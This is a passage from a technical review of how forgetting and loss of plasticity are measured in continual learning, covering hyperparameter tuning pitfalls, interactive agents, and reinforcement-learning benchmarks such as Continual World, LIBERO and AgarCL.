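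Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, add that many studies choose settings directly on the test data. They propose tuning a method on one dataset, then testing it with the same settings on another that has the same number of tasks and classes per task. In one experiment, they tuned on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on 100 different ones, trying 30 random combinations of settings and averaging over five class orders. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most leading class-incremental methods did not reproduce their reported performance, and the newest had the most trouble. One of these, BEEF, was so sensitive to its settings that training sometimes failed.

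*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) found less cause for concern, because tuning on the first task alone worked about as well on popular benchmarks as tuning on the whole sequence. The two findings are compatible, since a method's settings may transfer from one task to the next but not to a different dataset. The tasks in a split dataset are also unusually alike, because experimenters typically make them by randomly dividing one collection of images. This makes the first task a good guide to the rest, which may not be true in a real data stream and is even less likely to be true over an agent's lifetime.

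*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a practical compromise in which researchers tune on an early part of the stream and report results only on the rest. Simple methods also have an advantage because they have less to tune. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania used the same training settings for GDumb in every test, so its wins cannot come from tuning them for each sequence.

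## What changes when the learner's actions produce its data

An agent's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect what it observes next. A robot that turns left sees what is on the left and trains on what it sees. If forgetting changes how an agent acts, it also changes what the agent can learn afterwards, and a test on a fixed sequence of images cannot measure that effect.

### Different learners, different streams

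Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning in a way that covers both cases. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. The history $h_t$ lists all the actions and observations up to step $t$. The environment $e$ gives the probability of each possible next observation, based on the history and the latest action. The agent $\lambda$ gives the probability of each possible action, based on the history. Since the history contains everything the agent could have learned from, $\lambda$ covers its learning method as well as its current behaviour. The probability of a particular history is

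$$P(h_t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\lambda(a_k\mid h_k)\;e(o_{k+1}\mid h_k,a_k).$$

Continual classification is a special case in which the action is a guessed label, the observation is the next image and the right label for the previous one, and the reward is +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. The images arrive in the same order whatever the agent guesses, so $e$ does not depend on the actions. Replacing EWC with replay changes $\lambda$, but both methods receive the same images. For most agents, $e$ does depend on the actions, so replacing the learning method also changes the data. As Korte and colleagues describe it, the experimenter sets the order of the stream in a benchmark dataset, but the learner's behaviour determines that order in an interactive setting.

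Results are harder to interpret when the learner's actions produce its data. If an agent with replay earns more reward than one with EWC, it may have forgotten less, or it may have come across more useful experience early. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) note in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that tests of agents confound the ability to learn with the ability to generate informative data.

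Training every method on a recording of one agent's experience would give them all the same data, but they might not learn well from it. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested something close to this on Atari video games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two networks of the same design on identical data in the same order, but only one, the active agent, chose the actions. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that was enough for the active one.

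In a second version, they trained an agent, copied it and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy played very well at first, but it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to actions that the active agent rarely takes. The data contains little about these actions, so the passive network estimates their value poorly and cannot correct its errors by trying them. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent came closer to matching it. A recording gives every method the same data, but it can make a method look worse than it would if it chose its own actions.

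### How a temporary error becomes permanent

Forgetting can stop an agent from collecting the evidence it needs to correct what it has forgotten. In a made-up example, an agent repeatedly chooses between source A, which always gives a reward of 0.8, and source B, which always gives 0.5. It estimates the value of each source and picks the one with the higher estimate. After each choice, it moves the chosen source's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Both estimates start out correct.

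The agent then trains on an unrelated job that uses some of the same weights, and this interference lowers its estimate of A to 0.3. When it returns to the two sources, it picks B, receives the 0.5 it expected, and keeps picking B. It never tries A, so its estimate of A stays at 0.3. The agent earns 0.3 less per step than it would from A, or 300 less over 1,000 steps, even though it correctly predicts what it receives from every choice it makes.

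A fixed sequence would have kept showing A, and after $n$ more examples the estimate would be $0.8-0.5\times0.9^n$, which rises above 0.5 at the fifth example.

Exploration can give the agent those examples. If the agent picks a source at random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its steps, it tries A on a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of all its steps while it underrates A.

| Share of random choices | Average steps until A has the higher estimate | Average reward lost by then | Average loss per step afterwards |
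|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Grows by 0.3 per step | – |
| 1% | 1,000 | 298.5 | 0.0015 |
| 10% | 100 | 28.5 | 0.015 |

With more exploration, the agent recovers sooner but continues to lose reward afterward because it still chooses B at random. In this example, 10% exploration is better if such interference happens more often than about once every 20,000 steps, and 1% is better if it is rarer. An agent's score after forgetting therefore depends on both its exploration setting and how well it protects its weights.

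The direction of the error also matters. If interference had instead raised the estimate of B to 0.9, the agent would have chosen B three times, received 0.5 each time, and then returned to A, losing 0.9 in total reward. Ostrovski and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which acting on an overestimate corrects it, while correcting an underestimate requires exploration. If the estimate of A had fallen only to 0.55, the agent would still have chosen A and lost no reward, so reward alone is a poor measure of how much an agent has forgotten.

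An agent that learns to prevent a failure can also stop seeing examples of it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a case from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a player can win quickly by sending small, fast creatures into an undefended base. Good players block the entrance with buildings, so the attack rarely happens. An agent that trains by playing against itself would then see very few games that show why blocking the entrance matters, and a memory of past games might not preserve the reason.

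### What else a fixed sequence leaves out

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) proposes ten properties for an agent that learns throughout a long life. The last column of the table below compares each property with class-incremental Split CIFAR-100.

| Property | What it asks of the agent or the test | Class-incremental Split CIFAR-100 |
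|---|---|---|
| Task-free, non-episodic online learning | One uninterrupted life, with no task labels, announced boundaries or resets | Training comes in separate blocks |
| Stability and plasticity | Keep useful abilities and stay able to learn, revise and relearn | Tests both, usually over 50 tasks or fewer |
| Bounded capacity | Work within stated limits on storage, model size and computation | Usually limits only stored images |
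| Adaptive hierarchical computation | Reuse parts of earlier computations and spend more effort on harder problems | Not tested |
| Active sensing | Choose what to observe and in how much detail | The images are fixed |
| Persistent memory and long-range credit | Recall facts after long delays and trace late results to earlier actions | Each image comes with its label |
| Reward-independent learning | Learn things before any reward makes them useful | Not tested |
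| Predictive world model | Predict what different actions would lead to | Answers have no consequences |
| Outcome trade-offs | Weigh delays, competing goals and risks | The only goal is accuracy |
| Concurrent hierarchical planning | Build plans from reusable parts and run several at once | Not tested |

Meinert and colleagues call the list opinionated and say that an agent could learn continually without every property on it. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in one agent. The list is most useful for spotting what a test omits, and several of the omissions affect how a researcher would measure forgetting.

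**Lasting consequences and resets.** Most tests of agents divide experience into episodes and return the world to a starting state after each one. Meinert and colleagues point out that a reset can refill resources, undo damage or rescue the agent from a bad position. Suppose a delivery robot forgets how to reach its charger. In a test with resets, the failure spoils one episode, and the experimenter recharges the robot before the next. Without resets, the robot runs out of power and can no longer work or learn.

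Retesting is also harder when an agent's actions have lasting consequences. A researcher can retest a classifier on old images without changing anything, as long as its weights stay fixed during the test. Sending an agent back to an old task in the same world may use up resources or move objects, and it gives the agent fresh practice if the agent is still learning. In a simulation, the researcher can avoid these effects by testing a copy of the agent in a copy of the world.

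A classifier learns immediately which answer was right, but an agent may receive a reward long after the action that earned it. The agent must then remember what happened and work out which action earned the reward, which is called credit assignment. Meinert and colleagues cite experiments by Ni and colleagues in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, improved memory over long delays but did not improve credit assignment. Poor performance after a delay therefore doesn't prove that the agent forgot.

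Delayed rewards also complicate the score. Many algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $d$ steps away by $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives after 500 steps counts as 0.66 now, so the agent will accept it to gain an immediate reward of 1. Averaging reward over an endless run gives early and late rewards equal weight, but a single disaster then has almost no effect on the average.

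Two situations can look the same but require different actions. An agent that controls a camera can learn where to look to tell them apart. If it forgets where to look, it will act wrongly even if it still knows what to do in each situation. Meinert and colleagues also distinguish losing an ability from failing to recognize when it applies, much as Farquhar and Gal did for image classifiers.

Meinert and colleagues would withhold task labels and task boundaries from the agent, though a person may still give it an instruction during ordinary interaction. According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, in the most general version of the problem, every part of the environment can change at any time, but benchmarks often use a sequence of separate tasks, each fixed while the agent trains on it.

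### Problems without a final solution

Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning as a problem in which the best agents never stop learning. They start with a set of fixed behaviours, such as everything that a network of a given size could do with its weights frozen. Learning means switching between members of this set in response to experience. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single member of the set.

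Abel and colleagues' main example is an environment that switches at random between several small worlds, which share the same positions and actions but differ in their layout and rewards. Each step has a 0.1% chance of a switch, and the agent receives no signal when one happens. No fixed behaviour can be best, because each world has a different best policy. In an experiment with ten worlds, they compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action. The version that kept learning at a constant rate earned more reward than the one whose learning rate fell gradually to zero.

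By this definition, many standard forgetting tests are not continual problems. A 3 in Split MNIST is always a 3, so a network that has learned all ten digits could stop learning. But whether a test counts as continual depends on the chosen set of behaviours. If the network were too small to store the answers for every task, the best agent might have to keep relearning. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that limited capacity can make constant adaptation worthwhile even when the environment never changes.

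### Losing the ability to learn

An agent that must keep learning can also fail by losing plasticity. Dohare and colleagues tested this on far longer task sequences than most studies of forgetting use. In their benchmark, Continual ImageNet, each task is to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs. They trained the network on each task with 250 passes over 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 new ones.

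The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained at every learning rate tested did little better than a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The tasks were equally hard throughout. Forgetting can't explain the decline either, because each test came just after training on that task.

This decline would appear along the diagonal of an accuracy matrix but not in backward transfer. Dohare and colleagues observe that the loss is often severe over many tasks but may not appear at all over a few, so it could be absent from a sequence of five or ten tasks.

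The same problem appeared in a simulated robot ant that learned to walk using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When the experimenters changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. In another test, they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Even with constant friction, the ant's training data changed because its behaviour changed.

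Many units in these networks had become inactive. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units during training. It tracks the usefulness $u$ of each unit with a running average:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |v_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and the $v_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. From time to time, the method picks the unit with the lowest $u$, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the network's answers until it has learned something. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

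Continual backpropagation performed best of the remedies for loss of plasticity tested on Continual ImageNet over 5,000 tasks. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, also let the network keep improving. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

Preserving plasticity does not prevent forgetting, and the two aims can conflict. Meinert and colleagues note that continual backpropagation has no explicit way to protect abilities the agent isn't using. It may reset a unit that matters only for an old task because the unit looks useless for the current one. Dohare and colleagues did not test this in their CIFAR-100 experiment, because they kept training on the old classes to study plasticity separately.

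Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that such experiments may exaggerate loss of plasticity because their tasks change abruptly. When they made the changes gradual, for example by blending the pixels of consecutive tasks or slowly replacing one task's examples with the next one's, the loss was substantially smaller in all four test environments. Their explanation is that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution.

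Abrupt changes can't be the only cause, since the ant also failed on a floor with constant friction. Language models provide more evidence. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, measured how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

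At first, training on other languages helped most of the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model learned it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle for models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh for one with 83 million. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity when they mixed the languages throughout training, so the task never changed.

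Larger models took longer to lose plasticity, but doubling a model's size less than doubled that time. The largest model had 314 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at their scale. The finding is most relevant to agents that keep updating their weights, because an agent that learns only by adding to its notes can't lose plasticity in this way.

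### When forgetting is the right response

The usual forgetting scores count every drop in performance on old material as a loss. That is reasonable for images of digits, whose labels never change, but an agent's knowledge can become outdated. Suppose that source A in the earlier example permanently drops from 0.8 to 0.2. An agent that protects its old estimate too strongly will keep choosing A and lose 0.3 per step, as much as the agent that wrongly forgot A's value. If the test still counts 0.8 as the right answer, the agent that kept its old estimate gets a perfect score for retention.

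Kumar and colleagues propose judging agents by their average reward over an endless life, with a limit on computation. Under this objective, forgetting something that will never matter again is not catastrophic, and it can free capacity for something more useful. In one of their examples, a system predicts electricity prices by training a new network every month on the last twelve months of data. Discarding older data makes sense if old prices are little help in predicting new ones. But the system can't learn any skill that requires more than a year of data, and it wastes the computation used to train earlier networks.

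Forgetting is harmful when the forgotten situation is missing from the current data but will occur again (*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The agent usually can't know which situations will return, but an experimenter who designs the data stream does, and could score retention only on those.

Mitchell and colleagues' box-pushing robot also shows why a single rule for all old knowledge works badly. The robot has to push in line with the box's hidden centre of mass, or the box turns instead of sliding forward. The robot can find that point only from how the box moves. Because the centre of mass can be anywhere in the box, the problem doesn't divide naturally into separate tasks.

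Suppose the robot has handled hundreds of evenly loaded boxes and only five left-heavy ones, which it pushes badly. Then it starts to receive many more left-heavy boxes. Mitchell and colleagues consider a method that stores old examples and penalizes any change in the robot's answers to them. If the penalty is weak, the robot forgets how to handle boxes it no longer receives, but a strong penalty keeps it from improving on the left-heavy boxes because it also preserves the robot's early mistakes. The robot is a thought experiment, but the argument applies to any method with one setting for how strongly to preserve old answers.

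Replay can cause a similar problem. Meinert and colleagues describe Wan and colleagues' study of agents that learn to predict how their world works. After a reward changed in one place, agents with a large store of past experience adapted poorly because they kept training on outdated examples. But with the store cleared, the networks forgot what they had learned about places they did not revisit. The agents needed to discard one outdated fact and keep the rest, as an agent with written notes must do when one note goes out of date.

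### Why fixed tests are still useful

Fixed sequences are still better for some questions. Mitchell and colleagues want the field to move beyond fixed sequences, but acknowledge that these are reproducible, transparent and simple. Every method receives the same data, and a researcher can change one part of the experiment while keeping the rest constant. Much of what researchers know about the causes of forgetting came from such tests. For example, De Lange and colleagues found the stability gap in image classifiers before Pusch and colleagues found it in agents.

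Fixed tests also take little enough compute to repeat many times. Dohare and colleagues wanted to show that the loss of plasticity was not limited to one network or setting, so they relied mainly on image datasets. They argue that results from agents can't be as definitive, because agents need more runs, vary more between runs and affect their own data. They averaged 100 runs for the ant with changing friction, compared with 30 for Continual ImageNet.

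In the two-source example, a fixed test can isolate interference in the weights. If a researcher checks the agent's estimates immediately after the unrelated job, the estimate of A is 0.3, whatever the exploration setting. This measurement may be what someone comparing EWC with replay wants. The reward the agent later loses also depends on exploration and the gap between the two sources, so it is a better measure of the practical effect of forgetting but makes the cause harder to identify.

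A researcher can combine the two approaches by pausing a simulated agent at regular intervals, copying it, and testing the copy on a fixed set of earlier situations with its weights frozen. The original continues learning undisturbed, and its reward shows how much any forgetting hurts its performance. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used copies in a similar way to measure plasticity. The researcher still has to decide which earlier situations the agent should remember, and to update the correct test answers when the environment changes.

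## Benchmarks for reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on the results. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to get more reward over time. Most forgetting benchmarks for such agents use a series of tasks, as the image benchmarks do. The main difference, as Korte and colleagues note, is that a task is usually a new goal or skill instead of a new set of classes. A few newer benchmarks replace the series of tasks with one world that never resets.

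### Continual World

*Continual World* (Wołczyk et al., 2021) is a benchmark built from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. At each step, the agent receives 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper and nearby objects, and outputs four numbers that move the arm and gripper.

The shorter sequence, CW10, has ten tasks, including hammering, closing a faucet, pulling an object with a stick, putting something on a shelf and closing a window. The main sequence, CW20, goes through the same ten tasks twice. The agent practises each task for 1 million steps, in episodes that start with the objects in random positions. It learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control.

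Continual World keeps much of the classification format. Tasks switch abruptly, the agent knows when they switch, and each task has its own output head. The agent can't tell from its 12 input numbers which task the arm should do, so the experimenter has to supply the task's identity. When a task returns in the second half of CW20, it gets a new head, so practising it again does not restore the old head's score, although repetition reduces forgetting in simpler models.

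Forgetting is the drop in a task's success rate from the end of training on it to the end of the sequence, as in backward transfer with the sign reversed. Forward transfer measures how quickly the agent learns task $i$, compared with an agent that learns it from scratch:

$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_i^b}{1 - \text{AUC}_i^b}.$$

Here $\text{AUC}_i$ is the area under the training curve, which equals the average success rate over the million steps of practice. $\text{AUC}_i^b$ is the same quantity for an agent that starts from scratch. Suppose that agent averages 60% and the experienced agent averages 70%. The experienced agent has closed a quarter of the gap between 60% and a perfect score, so its forward transfer is 0.25.

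Forward transfer can't exceed 1, but it can fall well below −1. If an agent trained from scratch averages 80% on an easy task and one trained on earlier tasks averages only 40%, forward transfer is −2. A few easy tasks can therefore sharply lower a method's average.

### How much one robot task helps with another

To find out how much transfer to expect, Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on one task and then on a second, for every pair of the ten tasks. Few pairs had negative transfer, and it was small. Some tasks, such as unplugging a peg, benefited from almost any earlier task. In general, transfer depended more on the second task than on the first.

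Surprisingly, training on a task sometimes gave the agent little help when it met the same task again. This was partly because the experimenters emptied the agent's replay buffer (its store of recent experience) at every task switch, and soft actor-critic (SAC) then collected new experience by acting at random. Training on these random actions damaged what the agent already knew. Transfer improved when the agent kept its buffer or explored with its existing policy.

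The matrix also provides a target. For each task in a sequence of $N$, Wołczyk and colleagues take the earlier task that helps most and average the results:

$$\text{reference transfer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\max_{j<i}\,\text{FT}(j \to i).$$

For CW20 this is 0.46. An agent that remembered everything useful should score at least that high, and could score higher by combining what it learned from several tasks.

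### What the methods achieved

The table gives averages over all 20 tasks, from 20 runs in most cases. Success just after training is the sum of final success and forgetting.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 5% | 73 points | 78% | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 7% | 71 points | 78% | 0.13 |
| Perfect Memory (replays all past experience) | 12% | 7 points | 19% | −1.34 |
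| L2 (equal penalty on all weight changes) | 43% | 2 points | 45% | −0.71 |
| VCL | 48% | 1 point | 49% | −0.49 |
| MAS | 51% | 0 points | 51% | −0.52 |
| EWC | 60% | 2 points | 62% | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 80% | 0 points | 80% | 0.19 |
| Joint training | 51% | – | – | – |
| Joint training with rescaled rewards | 65% | – | – | – |

Plain sequential training ends with an average success rate of 5%, which is what an agent would score if it had mastered the last of the 20 tasks and lost the rest. The regularization methods (L2, VCL, MAS and EWC) almost eliminate forgetting, but agents trained with them learn new tasks much less well. Just after training on a task, EWC's success rate is 16 points below that of plain training, and L2's is 33 points below.

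PackNet avoids this trade-off. After each task, it removes the less important weights, retrains and freezes the others, and leaves the freed weights for later tasks. But it needs the task's identity at test time, and it needs the number of tasks in advance to divide up the network.

Replay does badly here, although it was among the best methods on images. SAC trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward they will lead to. The critic is needed only during training, so Wołczyk and colleagues usually let it adapt freely and protected only the actor. Their replay methods had to constrain the critic too, which they suspect caused the poor results. Later evidence fits this explanation. In a 2022 follow-up described by Meinert and colleagues, Wołczyk and colleagues kept old data but trained the agent to copy its earlier behaviour on it, which reduced forgetting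 and improved forward transfer.

Joint training isn't a reliable upper limit in this benchmark. Even with rescaled rewards, it scores 15 points below PackNet, possibly because the tasks' rewards differ in size and compete during training.

No method comes close to the reference transfer of 0.46, and transfer gets worse when the tasks repeat. For plain training, it falls from 0.32 in the first half of CW20 to 0.08 in the second, where the agent has already practised every task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity and poor exploration as possible causes.

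Forgetting can also slow later learning. In a separate experiment, Wołczyk and colleagues chose three tasks, A, B and C, where learning A helped a great deal with learning C, while learning B helped little or not at all. Agents that learned A, then B, then C benefited less from A than agents that went straight from A to C, even when they used methods designed to prevent forgetting.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable. According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), the original Meta-World tasks had faults in their reward functions, which the next version fixed. That paper uses the corrected tasks, which give the agent 39 numbers instead of 12.

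### LIBERO

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also uses a simulated robot arm, but its agent learns by imitating people instead of from rewards. For each task, the agent gets a written instruction, such as "open the drawer of the cabinet", and 50 recordings of a person operating the arm. It makes up to 50 training passes through the recordings and then moves on to the next task.

Of the 130 tasks, 30 form three suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot has to tell two identical bowls apart by their location. In the Object suite, it picks up a different object in each task, and in the Goal suite, it does different things with the same objects. The other 100 tasks combine these requirements. Liu and colleagues use 90 short ones for pretraining and ten longer ones as a fourth test suite, Long.

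LIBERO keeps the abrupt switches between tasks, repeated passes over the training data and resets between test attempts. All tasks share the same outputs, but the instruction identifies the task for the network. The instruction seems to serve only as a label, since performance did not change significantly when Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions with strings such as "Task 5".

The agent also trains on existing recordings, so its actions don't affect its training data. They matter only in the tests, where one mistake can put the arm in a position that no recording covers. A small amount of forgetting can therefore cause many attempts to fail. If an agent needs 100 correct actions in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds in only 37% of attempts.

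Liu and colleagues define forward transfer as the average success rate over 11 tests during training on a new task. Unlike Wołczyk and colleagues, they don't subtract the score of an agent trained from scratch. Forward transfer appears in the table as "learning score". "Drop" is the average fall in success rate on a task in later tests, and "overall" combines the learning score with the later success rates. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

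| Method | Object: learning score | Object: drop | Object: overall | Goal: learning score | Goal: drop | Goal: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 78 | 76 | 26 | 77 | 82 | 22 |
| Experience replay | 67 | 43 | 44 | 64 | 34 | 49 |
| EWC | 56 | 69 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 6 |
| PackNet | 60 | 17 | 60 | 63 | 6 | 75 |
| Joint training | – | – | 54 | – | – | 80 |

Plain sequential training had the best forward transfer on all four suites, ahead of every method designed to prevent forgetting. Liu and colleagues conclude that these methods hurt forward transfer. The result shows that they slow the learning of new tasks, but showing that plain training benefits from earlier tasks would require a comparison with an agent trained from scratch.

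EWC's overall score is below plain training's on all four suites, whereas in Continual World it ended 55 points above plain training. The shared outputs may partly explain this difference, since EWC also needed separate heads to do well on Split MNIST. But the two benchmarks also differ in their inputs, networks and source of training data, so the cause can't be isolated by comparing them.

PackNet has the best overall score on three suites. On the Long suite, it learns new tasks poorly and therefore scores 25%, compared with 32% for experience replay. Liu and colleagues suggest that the share of the network PackNet gives each task is too small for these longer tasks. They also found that PackNet's results varied significantly with task order, and that pretraining on the 90 short tasks sometimes made later learning worse.

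### CORA, COOM and newer task sequences

CORA, which Meinert and colleagues review, is a suite with four collections of tasks, based on Atari games, the procedurally generated Procgen games, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated household chores. It measures forgetting, performance during training, and success on tasks the agent hasn't yet practised. Each collection uses one set of outputs for all its tasks. Some of the methods CORA compares, such as EWC, require information about task boundaries, while a replay method called CLEAR (unrelated to the photograph benchmark of the same name) does not. In the household tasks, the agent also receives its current goal.

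COOM uses scenes from the shooting game Doom, which the agent sees as pixels. The scenery, the objective, or both change from one task to the next. The agent is told when the task changes, and it gets the task's identity through either separate heads or an extra input. Both suites switch tasks abruptly and reset the world after each episode.

The *CRoSS* suite (Denker, 2026) still has the agent learn a sequence of tasks, but with more realistic physics. A wheeled robot follows lines and pushes objects, and a seven-jointed arm reaches for targets. One group of arm tasks is modeled on Continual World.

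### Worlds that never reset

Jelly Bean World, from 2020, is an endless grid in which an agent collects some items and avoids others, seeing only the squares around it. In one version, the values of some items reverse every 150,000 steps without warning. The world suits continual learning, but Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) say in *Forager* that they know of only two papers that have used it. One likely reason is that it runs slowly and uses more memory as the agent explores, so testing better agents takes more computing resources.

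The Forager benchmark puts an agent in a world of fixed size whose edges join up, so the agent can walk in one direction forever. The agent looks for mushrooms, some valuable and some poisonous, which grow back after it eats them. The experimenter can change the mushrooms' values gradually or suddenly. The agent's score is its average reward over its whole life. Forager can simulate up to 100,000 steps a second.

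Tang and colleagues found that standard agents either stopped learning or settled into a fixed routine that was far from optimal. Methods that preserve plasticity helped somewhat. Giving the agent a memory of recent observations, through either a simple running trace or a recurrent network, helped more. Even these agents did worse than search baselines. An agent may therefore earn low reward in Forager because it sees only nearby squares and lacks the information it needs to act well, not because it forgets.

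*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh et al., 2025) introduced AgarCL, a more complex world based on the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a cell that grows by absorbing food and smaller cells, and its reward is its change in mass. If a larger cell eats the agent, the agent restarts at a mass of 25, but the rest of the world does not reset, and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained.

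In AgarCL, the agent's success changes the problem. A cell's speed is $100/\text{mass}^{0.439}$, so a cell that grows from a mass of 25 to 1,000 slows from about 24 to about 5. The agent's view also widens to keep the whole cell visible. Tactics that work for a small cell may therefore fail for a large one, even though no experimenter has switched the task.

Mohamed and colleagues froze the policies of partly trained agents and kept them playing. In the more changeable settings, the agents' performance collapsed over time. A frozen network can't forget, so the collapse clearly shows that perfect stability is not enough. But agents that kept learning didn't master the full game either. Three standard algorithms failed, as did three methods for preserving plasticity, including continual backpropagation. The evidence against the plasticity methods is weaker, because Mohamed and colleagues ran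 them with standard settings instead of tuning them for the game.

Meinert and colleagues also describe two intermediate designs. EARL lets an agent practise for long stretches with only occasional resets. Lifelong Hopper and Lifelong Ant never reset the simulated robot when its target speed changes, but the agent receives a description of how its new reward works.

The table shows which parts of the classification format each main suite keeps.

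| Suite | Announces tasks | Switches abruptly | Resets the world | Repeats one task in a block | Separate outputs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 million steps | Yes |
| LIBERO | Yes, by instruction | Yes | Yes, in tests | Up to 50 passes | No |
| CORA | To some methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| COOM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In one version |
| Jelly Bean World with reversing rewards | No | Yes | No | 150,000 steps | No |
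| Forager | No | In some versions | No | In some versions | No |
| AgarCL, full game | No | Rarely | No | No | No |

The last three suites are closest to the conditions of a long-lived agent, but they are the least informative about forgetting. They mainly measure reward, and Meinert and colleagues find AgarCL's overall score hard to attribute to any one ability.

### Tuning over a whole lifetime

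As with classifiers, experimenters usually choose an agent's settings by running the whole experiment many times. Wołczyk and colleagues, for example, chose the settings with the highest average performance. This is impossible for a deployed agent, which goes through its tasks only once.

A made-up example shows how tuning the learning rate on an agent's whole lifetime inflates results. With a fast learning rate, the agent scores 90% during the first hundredth of its life and 30% afterwards. With a slow one, it scores 60% and then 80%. An experimenter who tests both rates over the whole lifetime picks the slow one and reports an average of 80%. An experimenter who tests them over only the first hundredth picks the fast one, and the agent averages 31% over its lifetime.

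Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by tuning agents' settings on only the first part of their lifetime. They then ran the agents for the full lifetime with those settings and compared them with agents that used default settings or settings chosen over the whole lifetime.

| Test | Full lifetime | Tuning period | What changes | Result of early tuning |
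|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching falling balls | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps | Two parts of the input swap places every 10,000 steps | Performance collapses after the tuning period |
| Balancing a pole | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps | Nothing | Performance collapses after the tuning period |
| Four-legged robot | 1 million steps | 10,000 steps | The task switches from walking to running halfway | Better early on, then almost no learning after the switch |
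| Jelly Bean World | 1.5 million steps | 300,000 steps | Rewards reverse every 150,000 steps | Better at first, worse over the lifetime |

Tuning on short trials favoured settings that made agents learn quickly. In the ball-catching test, it gave a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate found by tuning over the agent's whole lifetime. In the pole test, it gave an agent that took random actions 1% of the time instead of 10%. The pole task never changes, so the agent needed settings suited to a long lifetime even when it had nothing new to adapt to.

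When Mesbahi and colleagues lengthened the tuning period in the first two tests, performance improved. The ranges they searched for the ball-catching agent contain 960 combinations of settings, so trying each one for a full lifetime would take 960 lifetimes. The experiment shows that good settings can depend on information that isn't available early in an agent's life, but it doesn't measure how much any particular published score is inflated. A 1% trial may also be stricter than many real deployments require.

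Several methods for preserving plasticity made early-tuned agents more robust, but the best method varied by environment. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, worked consistently well on the pole-balancing task but failed in Jelly Bean World, where penalizing weights for moving far from their initial values was most effective.

### A proposed test in a persistent world

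Meinert and colleagues propose a test that would combine an uninterrupted life with separate measurements of several abilities. The agent lives in a grid world modelled on Jelly Bean World and needs food and water. Both levels start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step, and the agent loses reward only when one of them drops below zero, so it has about 1,000 steps to learn what different beans do before that knowledge matters.

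Of the four kinds of bean, one restores food, one restores water, and a bitter one reduces reward. The fourth, a salty bean, adds 10 to food immediately but takes 10 from water ten steps later. It is worth eating if the agent has prepared for the loss, for example by carrying a water bean in its single storage slot. The agent can also earn reward by following a moving band of light, so it has to decide when to stop following it and look for food.

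The beans' colours vary by region, but their effects stay the same. Eaten beans don't grow back, so the agent eventually has to move on. It may later meet colours it learned long before. Whether it then eats the right beans tests forgetting without an announced task or a reset. The drawback is that the agent's route determines when this test happens, and an agent that never meets an old colour again is never tested on it.

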